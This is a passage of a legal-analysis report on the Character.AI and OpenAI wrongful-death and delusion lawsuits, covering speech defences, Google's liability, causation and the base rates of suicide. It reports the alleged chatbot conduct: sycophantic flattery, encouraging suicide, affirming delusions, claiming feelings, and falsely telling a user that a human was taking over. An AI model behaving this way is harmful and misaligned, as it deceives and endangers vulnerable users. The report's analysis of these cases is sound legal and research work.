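Bergman goes further than Conway, arguing in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) that a chatbot's output is not meant to communicate a person's thoughts. He calls the technology "purely a process of statistical correlation". He says a programmer may use an ordinary algorithm to promote a specific message, but a chatbot's developers set rough limits and then "it's on its own".

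The *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) from two digital rights groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), describes much more human involvement. Developers choose the training text, write rules about what a model should say, and pay people to rate its draft answers. A company could tell those raters to reward answers that criticise abortion, and the model would then reflect the company's opinion. The brief also cites reports that the social media company X's chatbot kept raising "white genocide" in South Africa because programmers had instructed it to. That example shows that output can carry somebody's message, but it is less relevant to a romantic reply that nobody at Character.AI chose.

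Bergman's argument is also in tension with his client's complaint. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) quotes Garcia's allegation that the defendants "design, program, train, operate, and control" every character, and she needs that control to hold them responsible. The two positions can be reconciled, since a carmaker is responsible for its brakes even though brakes express nothing. But the complaint also attributes the characters' words to the defendants, calling them "what they said to Sewell", which sounds like an accusation about speech.

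Even if Bergman is right that no person is speaking, users may have a right to listen. CDT and EFF cite a 1965 Supreme Court case about foreign propaganda sent by mail. Justice William Brennan saw no need to decide whether a foreign government had a right to send it, because Americans had a right to receive it. *The Listener's First Amendment*, an article in a student law review, applies this idea to chatbots but admits that the limits on such a right are fragile. Without firm limits, the right could obstruct regulation of any product that produces words.

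The weakest point in Conway's reasoning is that she let the company rely on its users' rights as listeners, but then asked whether a human had made an expressive choice, which is a question about speakers.

### The danger of political control

The critics worry most about what legislators could do if chatbot output were not speech. Bambauer says Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, asked whether Florida could then ban ChatGPT from criticising its governor. CDT and EFF imagine a law against chatbots writing wedding vows for same-sex couples. FIRE asks whether the government could make chatbots omit the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black American pilots of the Second World War, from answers about military history.

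FIRE adds that people have sued AI companies for defamation, which requires a false statement of fact. If a chatbot's output is not speech, it can't defame anyone, so anyone who fully accepts Bergman's argument would have to explain why those suits make sense.

Volokh also objects to letting juries judge the emotional effect of words. He told Bloomberg Government that *Romeo and Juliet* portrays teenage suicide romantically, and that authors should not face liability when a tiny fraction of their audience harms itself. The analogy works for a song or a play, which is the same for everyone, but it is weaker for a chatbot answering a child who has mentioned his age and talked of suicide, because the company can design a response to those facts.

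Bergman calls the idea that a minor has a constitutional right to "sexual grooming by a mechanistic predator" repugnant. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, says output can be speech and still fall into a category that the Constitution does not protect, such as incitement, threats or sexual exploitation. CDT and EFF concede that protecting chatbot output would not rule out all liability. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), which defends broad protection, also urges companies to work "tirelessly" to prevent such deaths.

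Franks's position deals with the political danger better than Bergman's, because under it a law against criticising a governor would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. But it would also make Bergman's cases harder, since he would have to show either that particular replies were unprotected or that the harm came from something like a missing age check.

Garcia raised a different objection when she told senators that the company's lawyers had withheld her son's last messages from her as trade secrets, while arguing in court that chatbot output is speech users have a right to receive. The two claims are legally compatible, but making both is awkward for a company whose defence rests on users' interests.

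### Google and the other claims

Conway's rulings on Google could affect companies that never run a chatbot. In Florida, a company that supplies part of a product can be liable if the part is defective, or if the company plays a substantial role in building the part into a defective design. Conway said Google would not be liable if Character.AI had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and supplied computer chips without which there would have been no product, and Conway let the claim proceed.

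She also upheld the aiding and abetting claim. Garcia had pointed to Google employees' research on the dangers of its models to show that the company knew of the wrongdoing. Conway distinguished Google's help from Twitter's in a 2023 case, in which the Supreme Court had rejected a similar claim over terrorism. Twitter gave terrorists the same service as everyone else, while Google had allegedly tailored its cloud services to Character.AI's needs.

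Evidence might have changed both results. In August 2025 Noam Shazeer swore that Character.AI's model contained no proprietary Google code or data, and said Microsoft and Oracle had supplied most of its computing power until March 2023. Goldman fears that the ruling could make any company that lets others build on its model strictly liable for what they build. The order doesn't go that far, since it relied on allegations of an unusually close relationship, but a developer that helps its customers adapt a model has some reason to worry.

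On negligence, the defendants argued that they owed Sewell no duty of care. Florida law normally imposes no duty to prevent a suicide unless the defendant has custody of the person, as a hospital does. Conway rejected Garcia's attempt to fit Character.AI into that exception, but found a duty because the defendants had allegedly created a foreseeable risk and were in a position to control it.

Garcia lost her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Conway held that the alleged conduct was not "outrageous" under Florida law, which typically requires offensive physical contact. The conduct was also directed at Sewell, and his mother was not present. Conway dismissed Alphabet without prejudice, so Garcia could have sued it again. The other claims survived, including failure to warn and deceptive trade practices. After Garcia had gathered evidence on whether a Florida court had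 power over the founders, they could renew their objection that it did not.

### The attempt at an early appeal

A defendant that loses a motion to dismiss in federal court usually has to wait until the case ends before it can appeal. As FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains, the judge can allow an earlier appeal on a debatable legal question if the answer might significantly speed up the case. Character.AI asked for an early appeal on the First Amendment, and Google asked for one on aiding and abetting. NetChoice (2025), a technology trade group, supported Google's request and warned of the consequences for cloud providers.

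Conway turned down four requests to file outside briefs, which she called unhelpful, according to Mealey's *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025). A week later she also refused to allow an immediate appeal. MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025) reports that she refused because the case would continue even if the defendants won on appeal, and because the higher court would have to examine Garcia's factual allegations. FIRE had argued that whether AI output is speech is a purely legal question. But Conway's own distinction supports her refusal, because a claim about missing age checks could survive a ruling that every reply was speech.

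### Why Section 230 is a poor fit

Conway's order does not mention Section 230, which covers only information that someone else provides. When a chatbot produces libel, the words come from the company's own model, even if a user prompted them.

Some lawyers disagree. Jess Miers argued in 2023 in Techdirt, a technology policy site, that Section 230 should protect ChatGPT because it produces nothing without a user's input. This argument is strongest when a user asks a chatbot to repeat a particular claim, but it is weak when a user describes a crisis and the chatbot composes a new reply, because the user didn't supply the harmful part.

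The more companies use this defence to present a chatbot's output as their own expression, the harder it becomes for them to say that someone else provided it. Goldman suggests that Character.AI relied on its users' rights partly to avoid saying who the publisher was.

Bloomberg Government reported that no defendant had invoked Section 230 in the chatbot injury cases by October 2025. In May 2026, National Law Review predicted that AI companies would try this defense but called success "highly unlikely" because plaintiffs were focusing on design features.

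### The order's authority after the settlement

A federal trial judge's ruling does not bind any other judge, and the January 2026 settlement ended the chance of an appeals court reviewing this one. The order remains published, so lawyers can cite it and judges can follow it if they find it persuasive. Conway herself cited an even weaker authority, a report in a case against Grindr, which ended before any judge had adopted the report.

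FIRE warns that early rulings on new technology can last, citing the 1997 decision in *Zeran v. America Online*. Hundreds of courts adopted its broad reading of Section 230. But *Zeran* came from an appeals court and gave a definite answer, while Conway expressly left the speech question open. Her product ruling is more likely to last because it gives other judges a way to let a case proceed without deciding what counts as speech.

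The same defence has since come up in a suit, not known to involve Bergman, over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The widow of one victim alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, saying it could not have known of the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. The widow replies that the First Amendment does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. No ruling had emerged by early December 2026. An appeal would go to the Eleventh Circuit, which never heard Garcia's case.

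## What do the suits against OpenAI allege, and can they prove that ChatGPT caused the harm?

On 6 November 2025, Bergman's firm and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in state courts in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Four concern people who died by suicide. The other three were brought by people who survived what their lawyers call "AI-related delusional disorder", which is not an established psychiatric diagnosis. According to Tech Justice Law Project (2025), all seven people first used ChatGPT for everyday tasks such as schoolwork, recipes or writing. The suits allege that GPT-4o, the model OpenAI released in May 2024, then became a confidant that deepened their crises.

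Only one of the seven users, Amaurie Lacey, was under 18, whereas the Character.AI suits all concerned minors. Bergman therefore can't use some of his best arguments for the other six. Adults can't cancel OpenAI's terms of use on grounds of age, and they weren't harmed by the lack of an age check, which is the defect least exposed to a free speech defence. Most of these cases depend instead on how GPT-4o responded to users.

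### The Shamblin case

Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old from Texas, died in July 2025. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), his parents allege in their complaint that he first used ChatGPT for homework and withdrew from them after OpenAI upgraded it to GPT-4o. They allege that when he felt guilty about ignoring his mother's birthday, the chatbot told him he did not owe anyone his presence because of a date on the calendar.

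His last exchange with ChatGPT lasted more than four hours. The chatbot repeatedly asked whether he was ready and suggested that his childhood cat would be waiting for him after death, according to Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*. Late in the exchange, it gave him a crisis line number. Its final message included the words "you did good", as quoted in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

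At one point the chatbot also said that a human was taking over the conversation. No such handoff existed, and the chatbot confirmed this when Zane asked. This may be the most useful detail for his parents' case, because a false statement about what a product can do is easier to call a defect than a sympathetic tone is.

The Shamblins are the first plaintiffs to accuse OpenAI and Altman of manslaughter. Their suit is civil, so nobody faces prison, but they use the crime to support a claim of negligence per se. They also rely on a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. That law fits the case poorly because the California appeals court in the Ozzy Osbourne case required active and intentional participation in the suicide, and nobody at OpenAI was following Zane's conversation. Manslaughter avoids that problem because it can be based on extreme carelessness. The parents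 also plead strict liability and negligence, each for design defect and failure to warn, as well as wrongful death and unfair business practices.

The plaintiffs want the court to make OpenAI end chats about self-harm automatically, alert users' emergency contacts and add mental health warnings, according to The Express Tribune. Ending a chat automatically could leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to, and an adult may object to a company contacting his family.

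### The other six plaintiffs

Lacey, a 17-year-old from Georgia, turned to ChatGPT for help. According to Fortune (2025), his father's suit alleges that the chatbot caused addiction and depression and then coached him towards suicide. The mother of Joshua Enneking, 26, of Florida, alleges that her son told ChatGPT he was suicidal and that it helped him plan his death. Jennifer Fox says her late husband, Joe Ceccanti, 48, of Oregon, came to believe that ChatGPT was conscious.

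Jacob Irwin, 30, of Wisconsin, became convinced he had found a way to travel faster than light, and spent about two months in psychiatric care. Hannah Madden, 32, of North Carolina, says ChatGPT acted as a spiritual guide, encouraged her to quit her job and left her in debt. Allan Brooks, 48, a recruiter from Ontario, spent three weeks believing he had discovered mathematics that endangered the internet's security. Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases* (2025) lists involuntary commitment, damaged reputations and debt among the survivors' injuries. Their cases avoid the legal difficulties of suicide, but juries will probably award less in damages.

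### The alleged defects of GPT-4o

Bergman's firm set out the suits' common allegations in a motion attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). The firm alleges that users became dependent on ChatGPT because it stored intimate details in its memory, had a human-like manner, showed "heightened sycophancy", prolonged conversations and was available around the clock. The point about availability is weak, because other websites are also available around the clock.

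Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user, even when the user is wrong or in danger. It can arise in training when developers reward the replies that people rate highly, since people often prefer agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that gave extra weight to users' thumbs-up ratings. It withdrew the update within days and admitted that the model had become too flattering. This is strong evidence that the company could make its product dangerously agreeable by accident and fail to notice before release. But that version was in use only briefly, and the suits concern conversations that lasted weeks or months, so the families must show that GPT-4o was also defective without the update.

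Memory makes the problem worse because it lets a chatbot bring up a user's earlier despair in later chats. OpenAI could also have used that memory to spot a user who was getting worse, so the plaintiffs can argue that it was both a danger and a missed safeguard.

The best evidence on safeguards comes from OpenAI, which acknowledged in an August 2025 post that its protections worked better in short exchanges and that the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew longer. A known weakness in long conversations, like Zane's on his last night, is close to a textbook design defect if the families can show a workable alternative.

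### Did OpenAI rush its safety testing?

The suits allege that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a single week to release GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, before Google launched new Gemini models. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, had about a week, and a company representative conceded that the schedule had "squeezed" the team. OpenAI denied cutting corners. The suits also allege that top safety researchers resigned in protest. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team on the long-term control of AI, left the week of the release and complained publicly that safety had lost out to new products. His co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, left without making that complaint.

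The evidence that OpenAI rushed the launch is stronger than the evidence that the rush caused any deaths. The preparedness team was testing for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, so more time on the same tests might not have revealed how the model would respond to a suicidal user. OpenAI also updated GPT-4o several times between its release and the events of 2025. Proof of a rushed launch would matter most for punitive damages, which punish a company for disregarding people's safety.

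### How OpenAI answers

OpenAI called the seven cases heartbreaking and said that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm the conversation and guide people to real-world help. It responded more fully in November 2025 in *Raine v. OpenAI*, an earlier suit over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine. The company attributed his death partly to misuse of the product. Its terms barred under-18s from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and barred anyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. It also accused the family's lawyers of quoting his chats selectively.

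The terms of use are the weakest part of OpenAI's answer, because a manufacturer must generally guard against misuse it can foresee, and a person in crisis is unlikely to consult a contract. The referrals help OpenAI more, but they also show that ChatGPT detected the danger many times and continued the conversation. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are a serious obstacle to proving causation, though the law does not excuse a defendant merely because the person it harmed was already vulnerable.

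OpenAI has since added parental controls and more links to crisis lines. It replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, restored it for paying users after many complained, and withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026. The complaints about its replacement suggest that some people had become very attached to GPT-4o, which is part of what the plaintiffs allege.

### How Raine differs

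Jay Edelson, a plaintiffs' lawyer, filed *Raine* on 26 August 2025 for Adam's parents. The Tech Justice Law Project helped prepare the case and was co-counsel, but later left. Both sets of suits plead design defect, failure to warn, wrongful death and unfair business practices. Bergman's four death cases add the claim based on the law against encouraging suicide, while *Raine* also names unidentified OpenAI employees and investors as defendants.

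Edelson's evidence is more specific about what OpenAI knew. The Raines allege that the company's own systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but nobody stepped in. Their amended complaint says OpenAI also twice relaxed its written rules on how the model should handle suicide, replacing a flat refusal with an instruction to keep the conversation going. If the documents confirm this, the family can point to a specific decision and its date, which would be stronger evidence than a general complaint about flattery. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their further argument that OpenAI could already block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for self-harm. This comparison is weaker than it seems, because recognising a request for song lyrics is easier than judging whether someone is in danger.

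The lawyers' strategies also differ. Edelson built his campaign around one sympathetic family, and his side promised to prove that OpenAI had rushed the chatbot to market (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). Bergman filed seven cases at once and told the court that his side was investigating dozens more. Filing many cases puts pressure on a company to settle and makes it harder to dismiss any one case as a freak event, but it also brings in plaintiffs whose evidence is weaker than Adam's.

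### What the families must prove about causation

A plaintiff first has to prove cause in fact. In California, the test is whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death and Product Liability Claims Over Teen’s ChatGPT Use* identifies this as the issue in *Raine*. The conduct need not be the only cause or the main one, but it generally fails the test if the same harm would have happened without it. For a design defect, the jury must consider what would have happened with a safer ChatGPT rather than with no ChatGPT at all. The Shamblins must therefore persuade a jury that Zane would probably have lived if the chatbot had, for example, stopped affirming his plan and pressed him to call someone.

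The general kind of harm must also have been foreseeable, though not Zane's death in particular. Law360 reports that OpenAI disputes foreseeability in the Florida State University case, but its argument is weaker in Zane's case. OpenAI's August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o warned that users might become emotionally reliant on the model, and the company already had software to detect talk of self-harm.

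Suicide also makes causation harder to prove, because courts have traditionally treated it as an intervening act, a free choice that breaks the link between the defendant's carelessness and the death. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that a careless defendant is not liable if the person who died understood the act and could control the impulse, but may be liable if the defendant's conduct produced an impulse the person could not control. If the defendant meant to cause serious distress, the conduct need only have been a substantial factor in the suicide.

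This helps to explain why the motion attributes delusional disorder to every person who died, including those whose stories otherwise suggest depression. A delusional person fits the *Tate* exception better than a depressed one. The label could hurt the families' case if the medical records do not support it. The California Supreme Court also held in 1988 that a church's pastors had no duty to prevent the suicide of a man they had counselled, and OpenAI can argue that a chatbot has no greater duty. The families can answer that the pastors were accused of failing to help, whereas ChatGPT allegedly encouraged suicide.

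### The base-rate problem

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI faces seven lawsuits alleging ChatGPT linked to suicides* (2025), so the estimate implies about 1.2 million such people a week. It doesn't show whether ChatGPT's replies helped or harmed them.

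Some of those people would die whatever the chatbot did. The World Health Organization puts the global suicide rate at about 9 deaths per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 72,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide each year, or nearly 1,400 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect. The true number could be quite different, because ChatGPT's users do not represent the world's population, but it would still be large. A few dozen lawsuits therefore cannot show that ChatGPT raises the risk of suicide.

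The same arithmetic does not rule out that ChatGPT caused harm. If it raised or lowered its users' risk by 1 per cent, it would cause or prevent about 720 deaths a year, too few to stand out in national statistics. Even a product that saved lives overall could have caused a particular death through a defect, as a defective airbag can. The families therefore need evidence about individuals, most of which will come from the chat logs.

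### What chat logs and studies can add

Asbestos plaintiffs had to reconstruct their exposure from decades-old memories and work records. A ChatGPT log records every message in order, so a jury can see who raised suicide first, how the chatbot replied, and whether the user got around a safeguard. Experts can also give the same messages to a different model to test whether a safer reply was feasible, but they can't test whether that reply would have prevented the harm.

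Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed Brooks's log with software for detecting sycophancy. In a sample of 200 of ChatGPT's messages, more than 85 per cent showed unwavering agreement with Brooks. But when The New York Times gave parts of the conversation to Claude and Gemini, both models responded much as ChatGPT had. That weakens the claim that GPT-4o was unusually bad, although an industry-wide flaw can still be a defect.

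There is less research on groups of users. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and found that those who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and more dependent on it. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavier use. In 2025, McBain and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, each 100 times. ChatGPT never directly answered the questions that clinicians rated most dangerous, but it was inconsistent on those in the middle range. The study tested single questions, so it reveals little about conversations that last for hours.

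Two studies from 2026 deal with harm more directly. Danish psychiatrists searched the records of about 54,000 patients and found 38 whose chatbot use appeared to have had harmful consequences, most often worsening delusions. Doctors note only what patients mention, so the true number could be higher, and the records can't show what would have happened without the chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore et al.) examined more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. In those logs, chatbots often claimed to have feelings and endorsed users' delusions. Because the participants were chosen for having reported harm, the results describe how a delusion can grow in conversation but not how often it happens. An expert witness could use these studies to show that the alleged mechanism is plausible, but proof that it operated in Zane's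 case would have to come from his own messages, his medical history and the people who knew him.

### The San Francisco proceeding

On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy ordered that one court handle twelve California suits against OpenAI together, as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). Bergman's side had asked for coordination and OpenAI supported it, while the Raines and the plaintiff in another of Edelson's cases objected. Coordination avoids questioning the same witnesses repeatedly, but Murphy also paused all the cases until a new judge took over, so *Raine* lost its head start.

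Judge Ethan Schulman oversees the proceeding. In August he approved four co-lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, a liaison and a six-member steering committee, and warned that he would restructure the team if its members failed to cooperate, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). One of the four co-leads is Rachel Lanier, who helped lead the K.G.M. trial team and whose firm represents the Shamblins alongside Bergman's, according to The Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*. Neither MLex nor the Lanier firm reports whether anyone from Bergman's firm is on the team.

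The proceeding had grown to 33 suits by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No trial date or ruling on a demurrer, California's version of a motion to dismiss, had emerged by then. If Schulman accepts OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service, the plaintiffs could still go to trial on negligence, as K.G.M. did. A federal suit over two deaths might move faster. In April Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause it because the state proceeding would not resolve all of its claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

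In June, Bergman's firm also joined a suit by Kristie Carrier. Tech Justice Law's *Mother of ChatGPT Victim Sues OpenAI* describes a chatbot that put engagement ahead of responding to suicide threats. In October, the firm sued for the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into conversations that convinced him life was suffering. Tech Justice Law (2026) stresses that he had no history of mental illness and that the police found no other cause, which would help the family prove cause in fact. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that his father counted the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" 32 times in three sessions. OpenAI could reply that Mathias himself had brought up a book about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius. He died two months after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o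 from ChatGPT, so his case also calls the company's later safeguards into question.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. They mainly accuse the company of making false claims about safety, and they cite sycophancy as evidence that it manipulated users to keep them engaged. A state suing over deceptive claims generally doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death, so the attorneys general can avoid the hardest part of Bergman's cases.
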